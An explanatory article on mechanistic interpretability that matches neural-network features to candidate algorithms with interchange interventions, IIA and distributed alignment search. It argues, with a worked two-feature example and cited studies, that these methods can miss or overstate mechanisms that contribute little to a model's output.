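# Matching hidden features to algorithms in neural networks, and the problem of mechanisms that contribute little

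## Hidden features, candidate algorithms and contribution to behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, by examining and altering the numbers inside them. One family of methods starts with a guess that the network carries out some small, explicit algorithm, such as adding column by column and carrying the one. Researchers look for the places in the network that hold the algorithm's intermediate results. They test a place by changing its contents and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network were using the algorithm. The test works best when the mechanism has a large effect on the output. Networks may also contain mechanisms with small or rare effects, and for those the results are much harder to interpret.

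*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with a copy of a neural network can explain every aspect of its behaviour in terms of weights and activation values. Such an explanation gives a person no understanding of the principles at work, which researchers try to provide by matching the network to an algorithm.

### Hidden vectors and single neurons

A neural network processes its input in stages, or layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, the hidden vector, on which the next layer operates. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, every layer has one hidden vector for each position in the text, a position being one token (a word, a number, or a piece of either). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the hidden vector at layer $\ell$ as a running sum:

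$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms each position separately. $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Many components add to the same vector, so any one of them may account for only a small part of it.

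A neuron is a single number in the hidden vector. Neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that each stands for more than one concept, and this makes them harder to interpret. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A researcher who saw that neuron active could not easily tell which of these had activated it.

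A single neuron can respond to several concepts partly because of the geometry of the residual stream. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation there singles out individual neurons, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space, and a direction usually involves many neurons. Another possible cause is superposition, the hypothesis that networks encode more concepts than the hidden vector has dimensions, which forces concepts to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, and cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every concept.

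A toy case with two neurons shows why a change of coordinates can help. Suppose a network stores two quantities, $a$ and $b$, as

$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Each neuron depends on both quantities, so overwriting $h_1$ disturbs both. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees separates the two quantities, because each lies along a direction that does not line up with either neuron. The new coordinate $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt 2$ equals $a$, and $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt 2$ equals $b$, so an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone.

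### Matching features to an algorithm

The general scheme, as used in the interpretability benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), starts with a featurizer, an invertible function $F$ that turns a hidden vector of $d$ numbers into a list of $k$ features. In the toy case, $F$ is the 45-degree rotation. $F$ has to be invertible because the experimenter alters some features and must then convert the list back into a hidden vector that the remaining layers can process. A feature here is any coordinate of the transformed vector, or a group of coordinates, whether or not it corresponds to a concept.

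The candidate algorithm takes the form of a causal model: a set of variables, with a function for each that fixes its value from the values of others. For two-digit addition the inputs are the tens and ones digits of the two numbers, $x_{10}, x_1$ and $y_{10}, y_1$. The model has one intermediate variable, the carry:

$$\text{carry} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 \ge 10\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

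The last digit of the answer is $(x_1+y_1) \bmod 10$, and the digits before it are $x_{10}+y_{10}+\text{carry}$.

An assignment is the claim that a chosen set of features $\Pi_X$, in the hidden vector at a stated layer and position, plays the role of a causal variable $X$ in the candidate algorithm. For example, one might claim that two features of the residual stream at the second number's token play the role of the carry.

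To test the claim, researchers use an interchange intervention. It needs two inputs, a base $b$ and a counterfactual $c$. On the side of the algorithm, the experimenter runs $c$, notes the value of $X$, and then runs $b$ with $X$ fixed at the noted value. Call the output $H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)$. On the side of the network, the experimenter runs $c$ and records the features in $\Pi_X$, then runs $b$ as far as the chosen layer and replaces the hidden vector $h_b$ with

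$$h^{*} = F^{-1}\big(F(h_b)\ \text{with the entries in}\ \Pi_X\ \text{taken from}\ F(h_c)\big).$$

The later layers run on from $h^{*}$ and produce the output $N_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)$.

The benchmark paper works through a swap with the base "17+25" and the counterfactual "30+47". In the base, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the counterfactual, they add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If that 0 replaces the carry in the base and everything else stays the same, the last digit is still 2, the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and the algorithm outputs 32. Because 32 is the wrong sum, the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. The experimenter then copies the two features from the network's run on "30+47" into its run on "17+25". An output of 32 is evidence for the assignment, and any other output, including 42, is evidence against it.

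One swap settles little, so the usual score is the share of swaps on which the two sides agree. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set $D$ of pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[H_{X\leftarrow c}(b) = N_{\Pi_X\leftarrow c}(b)\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. If base and counterfactual are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement between network and algorithm. With different inputs it is a stricter standard. An introduction to these methods from the Stanford AI Lab cites networks that perform a task perfectly and still fall short on IIA, because they reach the right answers by some route other than the hypothesised one.

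### Four featurizers

The simplest featurizer is the identity, which leaves the hidden vector unchanged, so the features are the neurons. An experimenter can then swap the whole vector or a subset of its neurons. Swapping the whole vector doesn't isolate the variable of interest, because it also swaps everything else the vector encodes.

Principal component analysis rotates the coordinate axes so that the first lies along the direction in which hidden vectors vary most over a sample of inputs, the second along the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. It requires no hypothesis about what any direction means.

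A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network. Its encoder expands the hidden vector into a much longer list of features, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the total size of the feature values, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. In practice the rebuilt vector never matches the original perfectly, so, as Geiger and colleagues note, a sparse autoencoder meets the invertibility requirement only approximately.

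The fourth is a learned rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the rotation so that swapping a few of the new coordinates reproduces the algorithm's outputs as often as possible.

DAS learns its features for one causal variable from the start. The other featurizers need a second step to select which features to assign to the variable. The benchmark does this by training a mask, a list of yes-or-no choices over the features, again with agreement under swaps as the target. All the baselines that select or learn features therefore depend on the same training signal, which is weak if swapping a feature barely changes the output.

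### What it means to contribute little

The contribution of a mechanism is the change in the network's output when the mechanism's value changes and the rest of the input stays put. The causal-inference literature calls this an indirect effect. With $m$ for some numerical measure of the output, the contribution of the features $\Pi$ on the pair $(b, c)$ is

$$m\big(N_{\Pi\leftarrow c}(b)\big) - m\big(N(b)\big).$$

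A common choice of $m$ is the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, for instance 42 minus 32. A logit is the raw score a language model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The contribution also depends on the component's new value. The survey by Mueller and colleagues warns that setting a component to zero, adding noise to it, and copying its value from another input are distinct operations that identify different components as important.

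A mechanism is a major contributor if changing it alters the output a lot on the inputs studied, and a minor contributor if the output changes little. A contribution can be small for different reasons.

Swapping the features may have only a slight effect on every input. Suppose that on "17+25" the network's logit for 42 exceeds its logit for 32 by 6, and swapping the carry features lowers the gap by 1. The shift is in the right direction, and a similar shift may occur on every pair tried. But if the network still gives its original answer each time, every pair where the algorithm predicts a changed answer counts as a failure under IIA. If the swap had lowered the gap by 7, the network would have preferred 32 to 42, and the pair could have counted as a success.

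The effect may instead be large on a few inputs and absent elsewhere. A mechanism that shifts the logit difference by 6 on one input in a hundred has the same average effect as one that shifts it by 0.06 every time, although the first determines some answers and the second may determine none. IIA, by contrast, can be misleadingly high when effects are rare. If the algorithm predicts a changed output on only one pair in a hundred, features that do nothing will still match its predictions on the other ninety-nine.

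The carry has a milder version of this problem. Of the hundred combinations of two ones digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random additions differ in their carry about half the time. For the other half, the algorithm predicts no change, so inert features pass the test. Mueller and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark by drawing half of the pairs so that the output must change. For example, with base "17+75" and counterfactual "11+71", the predicted output changes from 92 to 82. They also discard pairs on which the network gets either sum wrong.

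A third reason is that when an experimenter changes one component, later components may compensate, so the output hardly changes. The measured contribution then understates the component's role in an undisturbed run. Barez and colleagues mention one such phenomenon, the "hydra effect", among the reasons why locating a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

Finally, there may be no effect on behaviour for ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a hidden vector has the same value for every input. An interchange intervention then replaces the vector with an identical copy and changes nothing. Setting the vector to a value that no input produces may still change the output substantially. A dormant pathway is a route through the network that an intervention can activate but ordinary inputs do not. Partial swaps can activate one by accident,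 because a vector that combines features from two inputs may be unlike any the network produces by itself.

A feature with small variance can still contribute a lot to the output. Variance measures how much a feature's value differs from input to input, while its contribution also depends on what later layers do with it. For example, one feature might range between −10 and 10 but be ignored by later layers, while another ranges between −0.1 and 0.1 and is multiplied by 50 before it reaches the output. The first varies a hundred times as widely but contributes nothing, while the second can move the output by 10. Principal component analysis would nevertheless rank the first at the top and the second near the bottom. A featurizer can thus make a major contributor hard to find when its variance is low, which is a problem with the search rather than the swap.

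### The major-contributor assumption

The methods described so far rely on the assumption that the mechanism under study is a major contributor to the behaviour on the test inputs. Their users seldom state this assumption, and the literature seems to have no settled name for the problem of what to do when it is false.

The formula for IIA checks whether final answers are equal, so a mechanism can earn credit on an informative pair (one where the algorithm predicts a change) only if it can change the network's answer by itself. The Stanford AI Lab introduction makes the underlying assumption explicit with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that one hidden state stores the sum of the first two. Swapping that state from the counterfactual input [4, 5, 6] into a run on the base input [1, 3, 5] should replace the partial sum 4 with 9, giving an output of 9 + 5 = 14. If swaps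 of some other hidden state never affect the network's behaviour, Stanford AI Lab would conclude that this state has no causal role. That is reasonable for a three-number adder, but in a large language model the same result could come from a state with a slight effect, or from one whose work another component takes over.

Part of this problem comes from how the interventions are scored. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as a special case of a broader measure with three adjustable parts: a way of comparing the two outputs, a probability distribution over the interventions to try, and a statistic that summarises the comparisons. IIA checks whether the outputs are strictly equal and takes the average. A researcher can detect slight effects by comparing logits instead, and rare effects by drawing more pairs from the rare inputs. Taking the worst case instead of the average, which Geiger and colleagues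 attribute to earlier work on approximate abstraction, reveals a single large disagreement that an average would hide. None of these adjustments removes the effect of a backup, because the backup acts inside the network before scoring begins.

There is a fair case for leaving out minor contributors. Much of this research aims for a short description, and Mueller and colleagues write in their survey that researchers typically want abstractions that "capture only the most important mediators", where a mediator is any internal component through which the input affects the output. They add that studies often draw a link in their causal diagrams only where the component strongly influences the final output. This seems right for explaining most of a behaviour, because a description that included everything would just reproduce the network.

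The case is weaker when the purpose is to rule something out. Barez and colleagues say mechanistic methods are most needed for tasks such as verifying that a capability is absent, because behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. But a low IIA does not establish absence, because it could mean that the network lacks the variable, that the featurizer is wrong, or that the mechanism is real but too weak to change the answer on those inputs.

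## Learning a rotation that exposes an algorithm's variables

Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that learns the rotation, works best on tasks where the mechanism under study is a major contributor. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS with experiments on such tasks. Earlier work had looked for causal variables in groups of whole neurons. The paper's running example shows how that approach can fail, using a network small enough to work through by hand.

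The network computes "p and q". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network outputs true if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. The candidate algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them. Suppose an experimenter assigns $h_1$ to p and copies its value from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1). The algorithm would now output true, because p and q are both true, but the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it outputs false. The assignment fails only because of the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees gives one coordinate equal to $x_1$ and another equal to $x_2$. Copying the $x_1$ coordinate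 instead produces a sum of 1.88 and the right answer.

### How DAS finds the rotation

In a larger network, nobody can read the angle off the weights, so DAS learns it. The experimenter first chooses a site (a layer and a position), a causal variable $X$, and the number $k$ of coordinates to assign to $X$. Training starts from an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the coordinate axes but preserves lengths and angles. At each step, DAS takes a batch of base and counterfactual inputs, swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent then adjusts $R$ to bring the two outputs closer, while the network's weights stay fixed.

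With $M$ for a diagonal matrix that has ones in its first $k$ places and zeros elsewhere, the swap is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big(M R h_c + (I-M) R h_b\big) = h_b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(r_i \cdot (h_c - h_b)\big)\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the $i$-th row of $R$. The second form shows that the swap moves the base vector along $k$ learned directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone. It also saves computation. As Geiger and colleagues point out, finding two directions in a 512-dimensional space takes roughly 512 × 2 parameters instead of 512 × 512.

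If an algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can take its value from a different counterfactual input. For one variable, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \log p_R\big(H_{X\leftarrow c}(b)\big),$$

where $p_R$ is the probability that the network, after the swap, gives to the answer the algorithm predicts.

DAS trains on this loss instead of IIA because IIA counts matches, and a slight turn of the rotation usually leaves the count unchanged. The loss also responds to effects too weak to change the answer, so a minor contributor can influence training. On "17+25", where swapping the carry features narrowed the gap between 42 and 32 from 6 logits to 5, the loss falls from about 6.0 to 5.0 if those are the only possible answers. But the loss falls for any direction that makes 32 more likely, including one that has nothing to do with carrying.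 When the mechanism under study is a major contributor, its own direction is likely to lower the loss the most.

The result also depends on the starting matrix. Geiger and colleagues ran each search from three random starts and kept the best.

### Equality and entailment

Their first experiment used a hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. They trained a three-layer feed-forward network until it made no errors on new inputs, then tested three candidate algorithms that all solve the task. The first stores whether each pair matches, the second stores only whether the first pair matches, and the third stores the first object and does all the comparing in the final step.

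In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for the algorithm with both comparisons and up to 0.99 for the one with a single comparison. Without the rotation, the assignment of whole neurons closest to the learned rotation scored only 0.73 and 0.60. For the algorithm that stores the first object, DAS scored at most 0.52 in that layer, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The task suits the method very well because reversing either comparison always reverses the answer, so there are no slight effects to miss. Geiger and colleagues also learned a second rotation inside the features assigned to the first comparison, to test whether those features encoded the objects instead. The second rotation scored about 0.50 for the identity of the first object, so the features seem to encode the comparison itself.

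The same check gave a different result in their second experiment, which used BERT, a language model from Google. They fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". A negation reverses the relation. The main candidate algorithm has one variable for whether a negation is present and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, where the closest assignment of whole neurons scored 0.51. But the features assigned to word entailment split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT was storing the two words there and only appeared to store the relation between them. A perfect IIA can therefore leave open which quantity the features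 hold, if one quantity can be computed from another.

These numbers warrant some caution because they come from the pairs used in training and each is the best of three runs. The paper also reports scores for a brute-force search over groups of neurons, but they are identical for both tasks, probably because of a copying error. The broader argument for learning the rotation doesn't depend on those scores. On a 32-neuron layer, DAS took 502 seconds, while trying every group of 16 neurons would have taken an estimated 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

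### Boundless DAS and the price-tagging task

DAS still required a search over $k$. For a hidden vector with thousands of coordinates, running it once for every possible $k$ is impractical. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made the number of coordinates something the method could learn, and named the result Boundless DAS. It replaces the ones and zeros in $M$ with a soft mask. If a variable occupies the coordinates between boundaries $l$ and $u$, the mask value for coordinate $i$ is

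$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-l}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A coordinate with a mask value of 0.3 takes 30% of its value from the counterfactual and 70% from the base. Because the mask changes smoothly, gradient descent can move the boundaries while it learns the rotation. Training gradually lowers $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1, which sharpens the boundaries. The final test rounds every mask value to 0 or 1.

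Wu and colleagues applied this method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should answer "yes" only if the amount lies in the range. They settled on this task, which looks trivial now, after trying mathematics, logic and coding problems on several models of the time and struggling to find any that the models could do well. Alpaca got 85% of the price questions right.

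They compared four candidate algorithms. All four would answer every question correctly, so the answers alone cannot distinguish them. The table gives each algorithm's highest IIA across the layers and positions tested, next to the approximate score with a random rotation.

| Candidate algorithm | What it stores | IIA, random rotation | Highest IIA, learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.50 | 0.90 |
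| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the amount is below the upper bound | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | Both bounds, as one interval | 0.60 | 0.72 |

One of their examples shows what a swap tests. In the base, the range is 2.50 to 7.50 dollars and the amount is 1.50, so the answer is no. In the counterfactual, the range is 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount is 9.50, so the answer is also no, although 9.50 is above the lower bound. If "above the lower bound" is changed to true in the base, the left-boundary algorithm outputs yes, since 1.50 is below 7.50. Both runs originally give no, so a network that answers yes after the swap can't simply have copied its answer from the counterfactual run.

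The results for the boundary checks generalized well to new material. An alignment learned with one price range scored 0.95 on another. With irrelevant sentences in front of the prompt, or with "True" and "False" as the answers, the highest IIA for the two-boundary algorithm was still 0.83. On questions that Alpaca got wrong, it was 0.71, and the pattern of scores across layers and positions was similar, so Alpaca probably used much the same mechanism when it failed. Successful searches assigned only 5 to 10% of the hidden vector to each variable.

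Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a copy of LLaMA with random weights, to see how much it could find in a network that had learned nothing. The highest IIA was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. The score for that alignment dropped to zero on all of their tests with new material.

### What the low scores rule out

Wu and colleagues call the mid-point and bracket algorithms inaccurate hypotheses about Alpaca. They also say that failing to find structure with Boundless DAS doesn't prove its absence, because the network may encode a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. Both statements are defensible if "inaccurate" means that the algorithms explain Alpaca's answers badly. The scores are much weaker evidence that Alpaca never computes a mid-point.

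If Alpaca compared the amount with the mid-point but the comparison shifted the logits only slightly, it would match the algorithm only where the algorithm predicts no change. Its score would be about 0.60, roughly the same as without the comparison. The actual scores were higher. Rescaled so that 0 is the random-rotation score and 1 is Alpaca's own accuracy, they are 0.40 for the mid-point algorithm and 0.48 for bracket identity. These scores could mean that Alpaca uses these variables a little, or they could come from features near the end of the prompt that already hold the yes-or-no answer. Copying those features would make Alpaca repeat the counterfactual's answer, which sometimes matches the bracket algorithm's prediction.

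The search also covered only seven of Alpaca's layers and, apart from a control position just before the amount, only positions from the amount onwards. Alpaca must use the bounds in some form to do as well as it does, but it could store them at the positions where they appear in the instruction and read them from there, and this search would not have found them. For these reasons it is safest to read the four scores as a ranking. Geiger and colleagues recommend the same for any IIA below 100%, treating the algorithm with the higher score as the better approximation. By that standard, the boundary checks are much better approximations than the other algorithms.

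### Findings since 2023

Later work has also raised doubts about high scores. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with flexible non-linear maps instead of a rotation. The comparisons had been easy to find with rotations in the first layer and hard to find in the third, but with the non-linear maps IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The non-linear maps still gave an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

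They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map of this kind will match the two. The main assumption is that no two inputs produce the same hidden vector. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the vector, compute what the algorithm requires, and construct a new vector that makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then does the computation that the experimenter wanted to find in the network. A rotation is much too simple for this in general, although Geiger and colleagues found in their 2023 paper that even rotations could raise IIA on a random network if its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

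This makes testing on new inputs essential. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its IIA was low. They also found that IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though further experiments suggested that the hidden vector contained the object's identity. They suspect that their non-linear map was too small to isolate it.

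Researchers also dispute whether DAS can succeed through dormant pathways. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), which is part of that dispute, includes Boundless DAS results in which the learned boundaries took up 15% of the available space for one variable and 47% for another, far more than in Alpaca.

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends the method to pairs of networks. It learns a rotation for each network and copies features from one into the other, to test whether they encode a quantity in compatible ways. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS to study how language models choose a pronoun for someone already mentioned. A model might recall the pronoun given for that person, repeat the most recent pronoun in the text, or follow a stereotype about the person's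 occupation. In one model, OLMo-2-7B, the highest scores were 0.94 for recall, 0.64 for repetition and 0.67 for stereotype. Across the models tested, no single mechanism explained the choices, but a mixture of all three predicted between 91 and 99.5% of them. Dismissing the two mechanisms with lower scores could therefore have left out part of the explanation. However, the stereotype score may partly reflect recall, since the features for the two behaved alike in further tests and could be one mechanism.

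*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a Boundless DAS search for a carry in two versions of a language model doing four-digit addition. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. These scores depend heavily on the choice of pairs. Every pair in this experiment called for a changed digit, so features that did nothing would have scored zero, and the results are not directly comparable with Alpaca's 0.70. The 1.6% score does not establish that the carry is missing.

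Some researchers no longer require a swap to change the model's answer. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses DAS with a few directions and scores each swap by how much the probability of the counterfactual's answer rises relative to how much the probability of the original answer falls.

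## A worked example with one strong and one weak mechanism

A made-up network with two hidden features shows how both IIA and DAS can mislead when the mechanism under study contributes little. The network is small enough to work through by hand, so its numbers come from arithmetic rather than an experiment.

Its hidden vector is $h = (A, B)$. Each feature is either +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. The network computes the score

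$$s = 0.9A + 0.1B$$

and answers with the sign of $s$. The score plays the part of a logit difference between the answers +1 and −1. A always decides the answer, because it puts the score at 0.9 or −0.9 and B can shift that by only 0.1. But B has an effect on every input, since changing it from −1 to +1 always raises the score by 0.2. B also has a coordinate to itself, so an experimenter who swaps the second coordinate is swapping exactly the right feature.

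### The accuracy of the true feature

Suppose the candidate algorithm is "answer with B". Let $A_b$ be the value of A in the base input and $B_c$ the value of B in the counterfactual input. When B is swapped, the algorithm outputs $B_c$, while the network outputs the sign of $0.9A_b + 0.1B_c$, which is always $A_b$. The two agree half the time, so IIA is 50%. Swapping a feature with no effect would also leave the network's answer at $A_b$ and score 50%.

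"Answer with B" is a poor description of this network, because it gives the network's answer on only half of the inputs even without a swap. The full algorithm, which includes the weights 0.9 and 0.1, describes the network perfectly. It correctly predicts that swapping B never changes the answer, so the true feature scores 100%. A feature with no effect also scores 100%, because swapping it doesn't change the answer either. Under both algorithms, the true B feature gets the same IIA as an inert one, so IIA is no evidence either way about whether the network uses B. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a causal model with no internal structure is trivially faithful, and that more structure creates more chances for inaccuracy. The full algorithm has structure, but the part that involves B cannot be wrong on these inputs.

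Researchers usually keep only the inputs on which the network gives the algorithm's answer, which makes the problem worse. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this to separate failures of interpretation from failures at the task. For "answer with B", this leaves the inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), where A and B are always equal. The true B feature still scores 50% on pairs of these inputs, but an experimenter who swaps A and calls it B gets 100%.

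### The direction DAS prefers

Now let DAS choose one direction, $r = (\cos t, \sin t)$, where $t$ is the angle from the A axis. The true B feature lies at 90°. A swap along $r$ changes the score by

$$(0.9\cos t + 0.1\sin t)\,\big[\cos t\,(A_c - A_b) + \sin t\,(B_c - B_b)\big].$$

The bracket is the difference between the two inputs along $r$, and the factor in front is the effect on the score of moving one unit along $r$. Each unit of change in B therefore moves the score by

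$$f(t) = (0.9\cos t + 0.1\sin t)\sin t = 0.05 + 0.45\sin 2t - 0.05\cos 2t.$$

At 90° this is 0.10, the network's own weight on B. It is largest at about 48.2°, where $\tan 2t = -9$, and its value there is $0.05 + \sqrt{0.45^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.503$. A swap at that angle moves the score about five times as far as a swap of the true feature.

One pair of inputs shows where the extra effect comes from. The base (−1, −1) and the counterfactual (−1, +1) differ only in B. Swapping along the 48.2° direction changes the base vector to about (−0.006, 0.110). The difference in B has therefore moved the A coordinate from −1 almost to zero, and that movement accounts for 89% of the change in the score.

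There are 16 combinations of base and counterfactual. The table gives the score after the swap for the eight in which $B_c$ is +1. In these eight, "answer with B" predicts a positive score.

| A in base | A in counterfactual | Score if B in base is +1 | Score if B in base is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.000 | 1.806 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.100 | 0.906 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.100 | 0.906 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.800 | 0.006 |

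Seven of the eight scores are positive. Reversing every sign gives the other eight cases, so the network matches the algorithm in 14 of 16 cases and IIA is 87.5%. In both failures, the base and the counterfactual are the same input and A differs from B. Swapping a feature between identical inputs changes nothing, so no feature could score above 87.5%. An experimenter who ranked directions by IIA would choose this one over the true B feature, which scores 50%.

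The 0.006 in the table shows that the result is delicate. IIA stays at 87.5% only for angles between 45° and about 51.3°, and outside that range it is 62.5% or lower. DAS would still find this range, because its loss is lowest at the angle where $f$ peaks. The loss falls as $f$ rises, and for any given $f$ it is lowest when the A values of the two inputs have equal weight in the final score. At 48.2°, $f$ peaks and each A value has a weight of 0.45. The average loss there is 0.54, compared with 0.74 for the true B feature and 0.79 for an inert one. So the loss, unlike IIA, is sensitive to B's small effect, but it is much lower for the mixed direction.

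Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove the general result. Let $w$ be the list of weights with which the hidden coordinates affect the score, here (0.9, 0.1), and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two hidden vectors. The largest effect that a swap along one direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big),$$

and the best direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. With $\Delta = (0, 1)$ the formula gives 0.503 again. In a real network the result is an approximation that neglects curvature, but here it is exact because the score is linear. Swapping the whole hidden vector has the effect $w\cdot\Delta$, which is never larger. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole, and it does whenever the rest of the vector would push the score back. In the example, when only B changes from −1 to +1, a swap along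 the learned direction raises the score by 1.01 and a swap along the direction perpendicular to it lowers the score by 0.81. Together they make 0.20.

The formula also implies that the overstatement grows as the mechanism gets weaker. With weights of 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B, the best direction still has an effect of 0.50 per unit of B, which is 50 times the true figure. If A had a weight of 1 and B had none, the effect would still be 0.50. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses B. The direction could still be useful to someone who only wants to control the answer, since it makes the network follow the counterfactual's B in most cases, but it is wrong as a description of what the network does by itself.

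### Measuring the score instead of the answer

The simplest remedy is to measure how much the score changes. Swapping the true B feature from −1 to +1 raises the score by 0.2 regardless of A, while swapping an inert feature leaves it unchanged, so the two are easy to tell apart. This example leaves out the other sources of variation in a real network, which would affect how many trials are needed to detect an effect of this size.

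Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend logit difference for exploratory work. A yes-or-no measure can hide small contributors, and it can also make one contributor look like the only one that matters because it happened to push the result past the threshold. Probabilities have no threshold, but they can also misrepresent the size of a contribution. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The choice of measure can change the findings. In a study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last token of the subject looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

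The gap between the two kinds of measure can be large in real models. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) patched one direction in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model chooses between two names. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average but changed the chosen name in only 4.2% of cases. They argue that this shift is significant because three such components would be enough to change the answer reliably.

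However, they also concluded that this direction worked through a dormant pathway. A logit difference reveals small effects, but it doesn't show that an effect belongs to the mechanism under study. In the two-feature network it favours the wrong direction just as strongly as the loss does, with 1.01 against 0.20. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can happen when a patch simply damages the network, because the damage tends to make the network less confident in its original answer, which raises the logit difference in favour of the alternative. They therefore suggest looking at the logit of each answer as well as the difference. The learned direction has close to this effect on the base (−1, −1), where it moves the score from −1.0 to 0.006 and leaves the two answers almost equally likely.

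### Comparing the swap with a change in the input

The logit difference alone provides no standard for how large the effect should be. The experimenter can get one by changing only B in the input and running the network normally. *CEBaB* (2022) similarly defines a concept's effect as the change in the output when that concept changes and everything else stays fixed. In the two-feature network, changing B from −1 to +1 in the input raises the score by 0.2. Intervening on the true feature raises the score by the same amount, while intervening on the learned direction raises it by five times as much.

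Tanyel and Ayvaz found excesses of this kind in language models. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, intervening on a direction that DAS had learned in the last hidden vector moved the output three times as far as switching the whole input did. Across fourteen models, they changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the effect of switching the input instead of producing the largest possible effect. This brought the effects of the learned directions close to that of switching the input. In earlier layers, where other positions also carry information, they compared the effect of a learned direction with that of swapping the whole vector at the same place.

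A direction can give an effect of the right size without being B. If the pairs differ only in B, two directions give an effect of exactly 0.2. One is the true feature, at 90°. The other is the direction of the weights $w$, at 6.3° and nearly parallel to A. Swapping along $w$ copies the counterfactual's entire score into the base run, so it reproduces the effect of any change in the input, not just a change in B.

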